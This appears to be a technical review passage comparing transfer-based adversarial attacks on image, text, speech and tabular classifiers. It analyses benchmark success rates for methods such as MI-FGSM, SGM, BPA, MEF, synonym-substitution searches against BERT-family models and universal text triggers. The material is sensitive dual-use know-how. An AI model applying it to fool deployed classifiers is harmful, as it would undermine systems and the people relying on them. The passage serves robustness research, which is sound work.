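An attacker can run a generic method on any differentiable surrogate, but its gain may not carry over from one family of targets to another. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues has the broadest results on this. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps, usually from a ResNet-50 surrogate. Besides ResNet-50, the undefended targets were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers or hybrids (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, which computes attention inside small windows). They also tested five defences: an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote) and three systems that clean the image before classifying it (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

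### Attacks made on a ResNet-50

The benchmark ran methods that alter the image or the surrogate on top of MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM is the natural baseline. The table gives mean success rates for the undefended targets, excluding the surrogate. The gradient counts are typical values for each method, because the benchmark does not report how much compute each method used.

| Attack | What it changes | Gradients per step | Convolutional | Transformers |
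|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Baseline | 1 | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| SGM | Gradient through residual modules | 1 | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| LinBP | Gradient through ReLU | 1 | 72.1% | 30.7% |
| BPA | Gradient through ReLU and max-pooling | 1 | 92.1% | 58.0% |
| TIM | Blurs the gradient | 1 | 47.9% | 18.5% |
| DIM | Resizes and pads the image | 1 | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | Several | 94.4% | 77.1% |
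| GNP | Penalises steep slopes | 2 | 59.5% | 30.1% |
| Variance tuning | Adds gradients from nearby points | 21 | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) | Seeks flat maxima | 20 | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | Random noise and transformations | 26 or more | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing methods from different classes because an attacker can combine them, which is a good reason not to read the table as a ranking. The table still fairly shows what each method adds to MI-FGSM, since every method was tested with the same images, surrogate, budget and number of steps.

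The baseline, MI-FGSM, scores 27 points lower on transformers than on convolutional targets. A low score on transformers is therefore little evidence against a method unless its gain over MI-FGSM also shrinks.

SGM, DIM and variance tuning make the fairest comparison, because each reaches about 65% on the convolutional targets. SGM's gain falls from 15.4 points on those targets to 11.0 on transformers, while DIM's rises from 15.2 to 17.7 and variance tuning's from 15.4 to 23.9. Variance tuning needs 21 times as many gradients as SGM, but DIM needs no more than SGM.

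Comparing gains in points is less reliable for the strongest attacks. On the convolutional targets, MI-FGSM already succeeds about half the time, so no method can gain much more than 50 points. An alternative is to ask what share of MI-FGSM's failures a method turns into successes. If s₀ is MI-FGSM's success rate and s is the method's, both in percent, the share is

$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

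| Attack | Failures removed, convolutional | Failures removed, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| GNP | 20% | 9% |
| SGM | 30% | 14% |
| DIM | 30% | 23% |
| Variance tuning | 31% | 31% |
| LinBP | 45% | 10% |
| BPA | 84% | 46% |
| MEF | 87% | 76% |
| BSR | 89% | 70% |
| OPS | 97% | 93% |

By this measure, BPA almost matches MEF on convolutional networks but falls far behind on transformers. Among the transformers, the gap is smallest on the hybrid Visformer (75.1% for BPA against 88.7% for MEF) and largest on PiT (50.2% against 80.8%). LinBP loses the most of any method in the table when the target changes from a convolutional network to a transformer. It removes more failures than SGM on convolutional targets but fewer on transformers.

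Generic methods do not always produce large gains, however. GNP needs twice as many gradients as SGM and does worse on both families. Like SGM, it also loses about half its effect from one family to the other. Some generic methods barely beat MI-FGSM, and others do not beat it at all. AI-FGTM, which adapts its step sizes as the Adam optimizer does, has a lower overall average than MI-FGSM.

TIM does worse than MI-FGSM on both families. Against the five defences, which are its intended targets, it raises average success from 31.5% to 37.7%, with most of the gain coming from higher success against DiffPure.

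The benchmark's overall averages, which include the surrogate and the defences, hide most of these patterns. SGM and LinBP average 46.5% and 46.6%, although LinBP is 7 points better on convolutional targets and 3 points worse on transformers.

### Comparing at the same cost

The result changes if we compare only the attacks in the table that compute one gradient per step. BPA, which alters the surrogate's ReLU and pooling layers, is then the best on both families, ahead of DIM by 27 points on convolutional targets and by 17 or 18 on transformers. For an attacker who can compute only ten gradients per image, BPA is a much better choice than momentum or resizing.

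MEF overtakes BPA by 24 points on transformers, but it computes about 200 gradients per image. It is unclear from the benchmark how much of that lead comes from seeking flat maxima and how much from the extra samples. A fair test at this higher gradient count would use BPA's backward pass inside an attack that averages over 20 nearby points, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

OPS is even harder to rank. It fooled ViT 90.6% of the time in the benchmark, compared with 58.7% in the original paper's tests, which used a ResNet-18 surrogate and the default setting. The benchmark's stronger surrogate may explain some of the difference, and the benchmark run may also have used many more samples than the default.

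Computing time is rarely an obstacle when attacking photographs. The speed that Ge and colleagues reported for I-FGSM works out to about 5 milliseconds per gradient, if each attack took ten steps. At that speed, MEF needs about one second per image. The extra time would matter more when attacking a large model or millions of inputs.

Another approach, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate first and then needs only one gradient per step. It reached 96.5% on the convolutional targets and 82.0% on transformers, ahead of BPA on both. Because DRA requires no special component, this is the best evidence in the benchmark that a generic method can outperform an architecture-specific one with the same computation per step, excluding the fine-tuning.

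### Attacks made on a vision transformer

The benchmark also includes ten attacks made on ViT, but it lacks the plain MI-FGSM attack from that surrogate needed to calculate their gains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this baseline in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. They ran MI-FGSM from ViT-B/16 against the same eight architectures, with the same budget and number of steps, but selected their own 1,000 images.

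The LL2S paper's figures for its own attack agree with the benchmark's to within two points on every network, so it is reasonable to use the two sources together. The table gives means over the four convolutional targets and the three other transformers.

| Attack from ViT | Liu and colleagues, convolutional | Liu and colleagues, transformers | Benchmark, convolutional | Benchmark, transformers |
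|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.5% | 45.8% | – | – |
| Variance tuning | 57.5% | 60.4% | – | – |
| PGN | 73.3% | 77.0% | – | – |
| PNA with PatchOut | – | – | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| TGR | 63.5% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Forward propagation refinement | 59.9% | 62.6% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| ATT | – | – | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| ATA | – | – | 51.1% | 12.5% |
| LL2S | 84.8% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The results agree less closely for the rival methods. The benchmark's figure for forward propagation refinement on convolutional targets is 13 points higher than Liu and colleagues' figure, so small differences in this table deserve little weight.

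ATA and LL2S both rely on parts of a transformer, but their results on Swin differ widely. ATA (Architecture-oriented Transferable Attacking) targets regions where the model's attention is uncertain and the token embeddings most sensitive to change. (The benchmark lists an unrelated older attack under the same initials.) ATA fooled its own ViT surrogate 99.9% of the time but Swin only 8.4% of the time. MI-FGSM from ViT fools Swin 55.0% of the time, so ATA's gain on Swin is about −47 points. LL2S fooled Swin 92.7% of the time, a gain of about 38 points.

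The ATA result is also odd because the same examples fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time, and because 8.4% is lower than even I-FGSM's success rate on Swin from a ResNet-50. The benchmark's implementation may partly explain this. The attack's overall average of 47.3% obscures the problem and is slightly higher than SGM's average from ResNet-50.

PGN, a generic flatness method, beat TGR by about 10 points on convolutional targets and 12 on transformers. PGN used 40 gradients per step, whereas TGR changes the backward pass and needs only one. LL2S, which is built on transformer components, beat PGN by 8 to 12 points, but PGN isn't the best generic method, and the comparison didn't include MEF or OPS.

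When the surrogate is changed to Swin, methods that rely on structure may also need to be reimplemented or redesigned. Liu and colleagues left out TGR and forward propagation refinement because no implementation for Swin was available. They also had to redesign part of LL2S, which trains extra tokens and normally appends them to the input. PGN needed no changes. With Swin as the surrogate, it succeeded 83.7% of the time on convolutional targets and 82.7% on the other transformers, compared with 39.6% and 27.5% for MI-FGSM. LL2S still did better than PGN, but by only 5 or 6 points.

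*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports plain baselines from four surrogates at a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual size. Averaged over the surrogates, TGR gained 14.2 points over MI-FGSM on other transformers and 13.3 on four undefended convolutional networks. Nearly all of the gain survived the change of family, even though Zhang and colleagues designed TGR around tokens.

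PNA, which ignores the gradient through the attention weights, was less dependable. On the five other transformers, it raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 47.5% to 55.1% with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and from 25.9% to 29.1% with Visformer-S, but lowered it from 73.3% to 68.4% with DeiT-B and from 55.2% to 50.6% with CaiT-S/24. PNA also fooled these last two surrogates themselves less often, with success rates of 91.1% on DeiT-B and 82.3% on CaiT-S/24, compared with at least 99% for MI-FGSM. At this budget, PNA seems to discard gradient that the attack needs.

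### Why gains shrink between families

Part of the gap in transfer success is due to the target model. With MI-FGSM and a budget of 16/255, examples made on ResNet-50 fool ViT 14.5% of the time, while examples made on ViT fool ResNet-50 39.4% of the time. The attack is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, found the same pattern with plain PGD. They took six networks trained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained a new final layer on each of three datasets of small images. They kept only the images that all six networks classified correctly, to exclude ordinary mistakes. Then they attacked each network with a budget of 4/255 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other five.

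Li and colleagues gave each network two scores on a normalised scale, one for how well its adversarial examples fooled other networks and one for how easily theirs fooled it. On CIFAR-100, ViT scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a target, while the two ResNets averaged 0.59 as sources and 0.96 as targets. DeiT, ConViT and Swin, which the study calls hybrids, fell in between on both scores. The trend was much weaker on STL-10, a dataset drawn from ImageNet. The study also had only one pure ViT, so that model's scores may reflect its training as much as its architecture.

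Differences between targets account for MI-FGSM's low baseline on transformers, but they don't explain why LinBP's gain collapses there while variance tuning's grows. One proposed explanation, which also underlies DeCoWA, is that convolutional networks rely on local detail and transformers on overall shape. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) builds an attack on this idea. Because a convolutional filter covers only a small region, the attack rearranges values inside the surrogate's feature maps in an attempt to create the long-range links that attention provides.

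The Feature Permutation Attack (FPA) has two versions. FPA-R randomly shuffles all positions in a feature map, while FPA-N swaps each value with one of its four neighbours. Both act on a fraction of the channels, switch on at random, and add no arithmetic. For example, FPA-N might turn a row of 3, 7, 1 and 5 into 7, 3, 5 and 1. FPA-R could move the 3 to the far side of the map.

Wu and Luo used I-FGSM from ResNet-50 as the base, with 5,000 images, 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. They included three MLP networks, which mix information through fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. The paper's printed averages don't match its results for individual targets, so this table uses averages recalculated from those results.

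| Attack from ResNet-50 | Seven convolutional | Four transformers | Three MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.3% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 44.2% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| SGM | 53.3% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| LinBP | 55.4% | 11.1% | 14.9% |
| DIM | 55.4% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| FPA-R | 50.1% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| FPA-N | 60.4% | 25.5% | 30.8% |

FPA-N more than doubles the success rates of SGM and LinBP on transformers. If long-range links explained this gain, the random shuffle (FPA-R) should transfer better to transformers than swaps between neighbours (FPA-N), but it does worse on all 14 targets. The comparison isn't clean, because FPA-R affected fewer channels, less often and in a deeper layer. Even so, swapping neighbours looks more like adding a small random distortion than like attention. Wu and Luo mention another possible cause, that a fresh permutation at every step gives the attack a slightly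 different model each time. That would make FPA a form of averaging over models.

SGM and DIM tie on transformers in this table, but DIM leads by almost 7 points in the benchmark. The two evaluations use different budgets, numbers of steps and base attacks, so DIM's advantage may depend on these settings.

Gao and colleagues argue instead that part of the surrogate's gradient reflects decision patterns shared by models trained on the same data, and that the rest reflects the surrogate's own structure. Their method, COGO, strengthens the image's middle and low frequencies, which they consider the shared part, and weakens gradients they consider specific to the surrogate. To find and weaken these gradients in a network such as Visformer, COGO compares pairs of channels and reduces the gradient of any channel that largely duplicates another.

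COGO works well, but the experiment can't confirm the explanation for why it works. A channel that duplicates another is redundant within the surrogate, but this doesn't show whether other networks share it, and nobody checked the discarded gradients against a second model. Gao and colleagues report that COGO spreads the gradient more evenly across most of DeiT's blocks, but they measured this on the surrogate too.

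Model-specific gradients could still explain the benchmark results if specificity comes in degrees. Some parts of a ResNet's gradient may be peculiar to that ResNet, others common only to convolutional networks, and others common to nearly all image classifiers. A method that removes only the parts peculiar to the ResNet would help on VGG-16 and do little on ViT, which is how LinBP behaves. A method that also removes the parts specific to convolutional networks would help on both families, as MEF does. Testing this would require measuring gradient alignment with both families before and after applying each method, which none of these papers does.

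### Specialised methods as general ones in disguise

Defenders of general principles can argue that the architectural component targeted by methods such as SGM and TGR is incidental to their success. They can describe SGM as damping gradients that have passed through many layers, and TGR as reducing the gradient's variance. On this view, the architecture only determines where the attacker applies a general technique.

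There is good evidence for this explanation. In the extended SGM paper, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the benchmark's) applied the decay at every ReLU in P-DARTS, a network designed by automated search. This raised the success rate of one masking attack on VGG-19 from 22.6% to 31.9%. The method also improved attacks made on the attention-free MLP-Mixer. They now describe SGM as independent of architecture.

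LL2S fits the description too. It drops attention weights at random, shuffles the attention heads and switches off random units in the small network that follows attention. The attack therefore averages over models, because it uses a different variant of the surrogate at every step. LL2S also adds extra tokens, which Liu and colleagues train to resist attack while leaving the network's weights alone. This is a form of adversarial training that takes less computation. With 400 tokens trained separately for each image, the average success rate over all eight networks, including the surrogate, rose from 54.1% to 68.3%. Training one set of tokens for all images gave 69.8%, but small sets trained this way made the attack much worse, with a success rate of only 21.9% for ten tokens.

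Combining methods tests how far the practical conclusion follows. If SGM's gain duplicates that of a generic attack, adding SGM to one should help little. Wang and colleagues added it to several kinds of attack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table includes PGD; the point-sampling attack SMI-FRSM; SIA, which applies random transformations to blocks of the image; and RFA, which changes the surrogate's parameters. It covers six convolutional targets and three transformers or hybrids. It omits ResNet-152 because the figure there for PGD with SGM, 99.98%, is so far out of line with the others that it may be an error.

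| Attack from ResNet-50 | Convolutional, alone | Convolutional, with SGM | Transformers, alone | Transformers, with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.3% | 45.1% | 8.3% | 18.0% |
| SMI-FRSM | 59.8% | 70.5% | 23.3% | 34.5% |
| SIA | 66.3% | 75.2% | 21.2% | 32.6% |
| RFA | 79.5% | 86.3% | 53.4% | 66.9% |

On convolutional targets, SGM adds less as the underlying attack gets stronger, from 15.8 points with PGD to 6.8 with RFA. Some of that decline is unavoidable as success rates approach 100%. On transformers, SGM adds 9.7 points to PGD and between 11 and 14 to the stronger attacks. So SGM still helps attacks that already sample nearby points or transform the image, even when the target is a transformer. Since SGM needs no extra gradients, an attacker who already uses one of these methods on a ResNet has little reason to leave it out.

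The result doesn't hold for every edit to the backward pass. When Wang and colleagues masked parameters that seemed unimportant instead of using SGM, SIA's average success rate over all ten targets rose only from 55.0% to 55.1%.

With ViT-B as the surrogate, the same test does show an overlap, but between two specialised methods, SGM and TGR. Adding SGM raised the ten-target average by 3.6 points for PGD (from 12.0%) and 9.0 points for SIA (from 39.3%), but only 1.8 points for TGR (from 19.2%). TGR's starting point lies between the other two, so if TGR and SGM did different things, the expected gain would be between 3.6 and 9.0 points. The overlap makes sense because TGR's own scaling factors already do much of what SGM does.

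Image transformations also do better than token methods in these figures, since SIA's success rate from ViT-B is twice TGR's. But SIA averages over several altered copies of the image, so the two attacks did not use the same amount of computation.

COGO's two components allow a similar test within one attack. The frequency component needs images but no particular architecture, while the gradient component acts on the layer that computes queries, keys and values. With neither component, the attack succeeded 46.6% of the time on transformers and 30.5% on convolutional networks.

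| Components of COGO | Transformers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6% | 30.5% |
| Gradient suppression only | 62.4% | 45.9% |
| Frequency enhancement only | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| Both | 78.0% | 63.7% |

Gradient suppression adds about 15 points on either family when used alone, but only 5 to 8 when the attack already includes the frequency component. Roughly half to two thirds of its effect therefore duplicates what the attacker could get by altering the image, though the rest is still useful.

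Feature permutation loses much less of its gain when combined with another method. Wu and Luo added FPA-N to DIM and raised its success rate on the four transformers from 11.0% to 31.6%, compared with 25.5% for FPA-N alone. Resizing the image and rearranging the surrogate's features evidently produce different kinds of variation, although both count as averaging.

An attack called LLTA combines random resizing with adjustable decay factors on a ResNet's skip connections. In the benchmark, it reached 91.8% on convolutional targets and 62.7% on transformers, compared with 64.9% and 33.9% for SGM alone and 64.8% and 40.5% for DIM alone. LLTA also learns its decay factors during the attack and probably computes more gradients than either, so its gain can't be attributed entirely to the combination.

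## Text, speech and tabular data

Nearly every success rate so far comes from photographs, which are unusually well suited to transfer attacks. An attacker can slightly raise or lower the value of any pixel, set a single limit for all the changes, and resize or shift the picture without changing what it shows. Text, speech and tables each lack at least one of these advantages. Attacking several surrogates at once should be the easiest method to apply to them, because it only requires other models that accept the same input.

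### Why a small step fails on text

A text classifier splits a sentence into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Embeddings are continuous, so backpropagation gives a gradient for every number in them, just as it does for pixels. But the attacker has to submit text, and almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a token.

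Suppose each word's embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (1.0, 0.2), "great" at (1.4, 0.6) and "bad" at (−0.8, 0.1). If the loss gradient at "good" is (−2, 1), an FGSM step of 0.1 moves the vector to (0.9, 0.3). The nearest word is still "good", so turning the vector back into text undoes the attack.

The gradient can still help to rank replacements. If g is the gradient for the current word's embedding e, switching to a word with embedding e′ changes the loss by about

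$$\Delta J \approx (e' - e)\cdot g$$

This gives −0.4 for "great" and +3.5 for "bad". The attacker would pick "bad", but that reverses the meaning of the review, so a classifier that changed its answer would be right. The attacker therefore needs a list of acceptable synonyms to limit the change, as the perturbation budget does for images. The estimate is also less reliable than for pixels, because replacing a word is a larger step than slightly changing a pixel.

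### Attacks that search for words

Many attacks on text classifiers search for effective word replacements instead of using gradients. If each word in a 20-word sentence has three synonyms, the sentence has 4²⁰ versions, more than a trillion. A greedy attack called PWWS starts with the 60 single replacements. It ranks them by how much each lowers the probability of the correct label and how much the original word matters to the prediction, then applies them in that order until the label changes. A genetic attack (GA) keeps a population of altered sentences, combines the most effective ones and makes further random changes. Both attacks need only the surrogate's output probabilities, not the gradients that MI-FGSM requires.

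*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used these two attacks to measure transfer among 63 classifiers. They included convolutional networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time) and three BERT-family transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. The two datasets were film reviews and news articles sorted by topic. The attacks could replace words only with synonyms of the same part of speech from WordNet, a dictionary database. For each surrogate, the team tested 500 examples that had already fooled it, so the transfer rates use the filtered definition of success.

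They changed one property of the surrogate at a time to isolate its effect. As a baseline, they trained a second copy of each target from a different random start and measured transfer between the two copies. The table shows how far transfer fell below this baseline on average, in percentage points.

| What differs between surrogate and target | News, PWWS | News, GA | Reviews, PWWS | Reviews, GA |
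|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Type of embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Differences in tokenisation matter most in all four columns. But the genetic attack drops by at most five points even when the tokenisation differs, so the choice of attack can matter more than any mismatch between the models.

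Tokenisation probably affects transfer because models with different tokenisation represent the same replacement differently. A word-based model gives "flaws" and "flaw" separate embeddings, while a character-based model receives the same letters except for one. With PWWS on the news data, adversarial examples made against word-based models fooled other word-based models 39% to 50% of the time but character-based models only about 22% of the time. Ordinary image classifiers do not have this mismatch because they all take the same pixels as input.

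Transfer between architectures is asymmetric, as it is between vision transformers and ResNets. Adversarial examples made on the BERT family fooled convolutional classifiers 34.8% of the time, but those made on convolutional classifiers fooled the BERT family only 16.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues observe that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. BERT models also use different tokens and far more training text than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

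### Averaging and shared data in text

Averaging over models carries over to text with no change to the principle. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of several classifiers and ran the search on the result. They used a second genetic algorithm to choose the members, scoring each candidate set S by

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\;\max_{s \in S,\, s \ne t}\;\min_{a \in A}\; r(s,t,a)$$

where T is a pool of targets, A is the set of attacks and r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from s to t with attack a. The minimum gives each member its rate under the weaker attack, and the maximum credits the set with its best member for each target. A set therefore scores well when its members succeed on different targets.

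These ensembles clearly beat single surrogates and in some cases beat a second copy of the target, although the gains shrank beyond six members. However, the selection used transfer rates to models in the pool, which a real attacker could not measure for an unseen target. Ensembles that a researcher chose for variety usually did somewhat worse, especially when small.

The team then reduced the attack to a list of word replacements. For each permitted replacement of w by ŵ in texts with label y, they averaged the change in the ensemble's logits g:

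$$h = \mathrm{mean}\Big[g_y(x) - g_y(\hat{x}) + \sum_{z \ne y}\big(g_z(\hat{x}) - g_z(x)\big)\Big]$$

x̂ is the text after the replacement. If a replacement lowers the "positive" logit by 0.8 and raises the "negative" logit by 0.5, it scores 1.3 on that text. An attacker uses the highest-scoring replacements to change up to 30% of the words in a new text, without querying the target model.

For comparison, they made a second list without a model, based on how strongly each word is associated with each label in the training data. The table also includes results for PWWS and GA run directly on the target.

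| Attack | Queries per text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from an ensemble | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from word statistics | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS on the target | 98–178 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| GA on the target | 131–498 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

The second row is good evidence that adversarial examples transfer because models learn the same patterns from their data. On film reviews, rules built from word counts alone fooled the classifiers 79% of the time. The ensemble's rules did better, especially on news, so the models provide some useful information beyond the word counts.

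The success rates probably overstate the threat, because some of the replacements are doubtful synonyms. The rules for positive reviews include changing "brilliant" to "brainy" and "average" to "mediocre", which changes the reviewer's opinion. One altered news story refers to "Nortel Web" instead of "Nortel Networks", which a reader would notice.

The six models used to derive the rules were also among the 63 targets. A cleaner test used three models that were not used in the selection, and a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rules fooled these models 68% to 74% of the time, about as often as TextFooler, an attack that queried each target roughly 24 times per example.

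Other attacks search for a trigger, a phrase that misleads a classifier when added to any text. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers generated using an LSTM reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%. They also reduced the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews by 18% to 34%.

Among architecture-specific methods, SGM has the strongest evidence of working on text. In the extended SGM paper, Wang and colleagues report that adding the decay to an attack generated on one language model raised its success on all four target models. SGM is therefore not limited to images, but a result from one surrogate doesn't establish whether it would outperform a generic method using the same amount of computation.

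### Why speech attacks often fail to transfer

Speech allows small continuous steps. A one-second recording may consist of 16,000 numbers, and an attacker can change each of them slightly, as with pixels. Researchers often measure the change by the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the perturbation δ has a thousandth of the recording's energy, or about 3% of its amplitude. Earlier work found that targeted attacks almost never transferred between large speech recognisers, even when the models were trained with identical settings and the same random seed.

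*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues) investigated the cause of limited transfer by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. The experiments began with DeepSpeech, a full-sized system, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever was changed. The team then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken numbers one to nine.

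The small recogniser still had the usual stages. It cut the recording into short overlapping frames and summarised each with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the sound's energy in different frequency bands and discard fine detail. A recurrent network then assigned a character to each frame, and a final step merged repeated characters, turning "ccaatt" into "cat".

For each design, the team trained five copies with identical settings and attacked recordings that all five transcribed correctly. The attack tried to turn each number into each of the others. It ran for 500 steps, and the team saved only examples on which the surrogate was more than 99% confident. An example counted as transferring if another copy also transcribed it as the target number.

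| Change to the recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trained on images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences | 4% |

The output has the largest effect, because an attack must make a recogniser produce a whole series of mistakes in the right order, rather than the single mistake needed from a classifier. If each of 50 frames independently had a 98% chance of matching the attacker's target, all 50 would match only 36% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, but the calculation shows why targeted transfer would fall so quickly as sequences get longer.

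The image result is less informative because the model was poorly matched to images. Abdullah and colleagues fed the pictures into a speech recogniser by joining the rows of pixels into one long list, which separates vertically adjacent pixels, and then computing MFCCs from it. The fall to 19% therefore does not show that attacks on images generally transfer less well than attacks on speech.

### Shared pretraining

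Later speech recognisers usually begin with self-supervised pretraining, learning from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound. They are then fine-tuned on transcribed speech. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found that targeted attacks transfer well between such models, even though these models also produce long sequences.

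The attack perturbed 85 recordings, each three to seven seconds long, at about 30 decibels. Each recording had a randomly chosen target sentence of similar length. The attack minimised the summed losses of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, for 10,000 steps. To guard against overfitting to the surrogates, it kept the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec.

Their targeted success rate is 1 minus the word error rate, measured against the attacker's sentence. If the target model gets three words wrong in a ten-word sentence, the attack scores 70%. The rate therefore gives credit for partial success, and it is more lenient than the measure of Abdullah and colleagues. The untargeted rate is the word error rate against the true transcript, capped at 100%.

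| Target's self-supervised pretraining | Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same collections of recordings as the surrogates | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| On other recordings, or on a wider mixture | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| None | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

One of the four models without this pretraining, a transformer with no recurrent network, reached only 6.5%. So although removing the recurrent network doubled transfer between small recognisers, it does not make a large one vulnerable.

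In a second experiment, Olivier and colleagues compared Wav2Vec2 models with and without pretraining, keeping the architecture the same. They used one surrogate at a time and measured success by matching characters instead of words. Two unrelated sentences match on 15% to 20% of their characters. Attacks between separately pretrained models that were fine-tuned on plenty of speech scored about 25% to 47%. Attacks from these models on models trained from scratch scored at most 11%. Attacks between models trained from scratch scored 19% to 23%, little better than chance.

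Lower accuracy does not seem to explain why the models trained from scratch were resistant, because a pretrained model with a similar error rate, fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech, was still vulnerable, at about 43%. That model made a poor surrogate, and the version fine-tuned on one hour was worse. Pretraining therefore matters in both the surrogate and the target, and the surrogate also needs enough fine-tuning.

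Olivier and colleagues propose that pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features, and that a targeted attack needs a large overlap to transfer. Shared data doesn't fully explain the overlap. WavLM's pretraining data included the recordings used for the surrogates, along with two other collections, yet the targeted attack reached only 21.7% on it. WavLM was also trained to remove noise, which may have made it more resistant. *TransferBreaker* (2026) addresses how to defend fine-tuned speech recognisers by breaking transfer between them.

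### Generic methods on speech

Two generic techniques appear to help with speech. One is to leave dropout on in the surrogate during the attack, as Olivier and colleagues did, so that each step uses a slightly different network. In the example they plotted, turning dropout off made the loss fall faster on the surrogate but left it much higher on the targets, as the overfitting explanation predicts. They report that dropout greatly helped in general, but loss curves for a single recording are weak evidence of how much it helps.

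The other technique is random noise. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that transfer may depend more on the robustness of the adversarial features than on the similarity of the models. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that used a model of random noise during optimisation and transferred from the Kaldi recogniser to iFlytek, a commercial system. The principle is the same as averaging over nearby inputs. The results on pretraining suggest that similarity still matters a great deal. However, the models may need to be similar in what they have learned, since models with nearly the same architecture can differ widely in transfer.

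### Tables and malware

An attacker can change the numbers in a table of loan applications continuously, but rules connect the table's columns. Suppose an interest-free loan of $10,000 is repaid in 40 monthly payments of $250. An attack that follows the gradient might reduce the loan by 2% to $9,800 and raise the payments by 2% to $255. Forty payments of $255 total $10,200, so a lender's software could reject the record as inconsistent.

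Repairing a perturbed record can lower the loss that the attack was meant to raise. Suppose lowering the loan by 2% raises the classifier's loss by 0.3, raising the payments by 2% raises it by 0.5, and reversing either change reverses its effect. If the attacker keeps the loan at $9,800 and corrects the payments to $245, also 2% lower than the original, the loss falls by 0.2. Raising both amounts by 2% is valid and increases the loss by 0.2. The best valid change therefore raises the loan amount, whereas an ordinary FGSM step would lower it.

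One way to include such rules is to subtract a penalty from the attack's objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\sum_k v_k(x+\delta)$$

where v_k measures how far the record breaks rule k and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the loan example, v could be the difference between the loan and the sum of its payments, which is $400 for the contradictory record. Other rules are harder to differentiate. A column may allow only whole numbers or a few categories, and the attacker may be unable to alter some columns at all. In the malware test by Demontis and colleagues, for instance, the attacker could add features to an app but not remove them.

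*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) handles the rules by combining a gradient attack with a search. Tests in ten scenarios, which varied what the attacker knew, showed that the attacker must know the relationships between columns to produce valid examples, but doesn't need the target's architecture or training records. A surrogate trained on other records from the same distribution is enough.

*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, reports that ignoring the rules for valid records makes models look more robust than they are, and can lead developers to choose worse architectures and defences. A likely reason is that, although an attacker without rules has more freedom, many of the resulting records are invalid and count as failed attacks.

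Adversarial examples can also transfer from neural networks to decision trees. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies pretrained models that read a set of labelled records, called the context, each time they make a prediction. A user can adapt such a model to a new table by changing the records instead of retraining it. The study generated examples with the constrained attack, using five random seeds, and tested them on other models. Random forests and XGBoost, both built from many decision trees, were sometimes more vulnerable to examples from foundation models than to those from other tree models. Transfer varied greatly with the dataset and the source and target architectures, but little with the seed.

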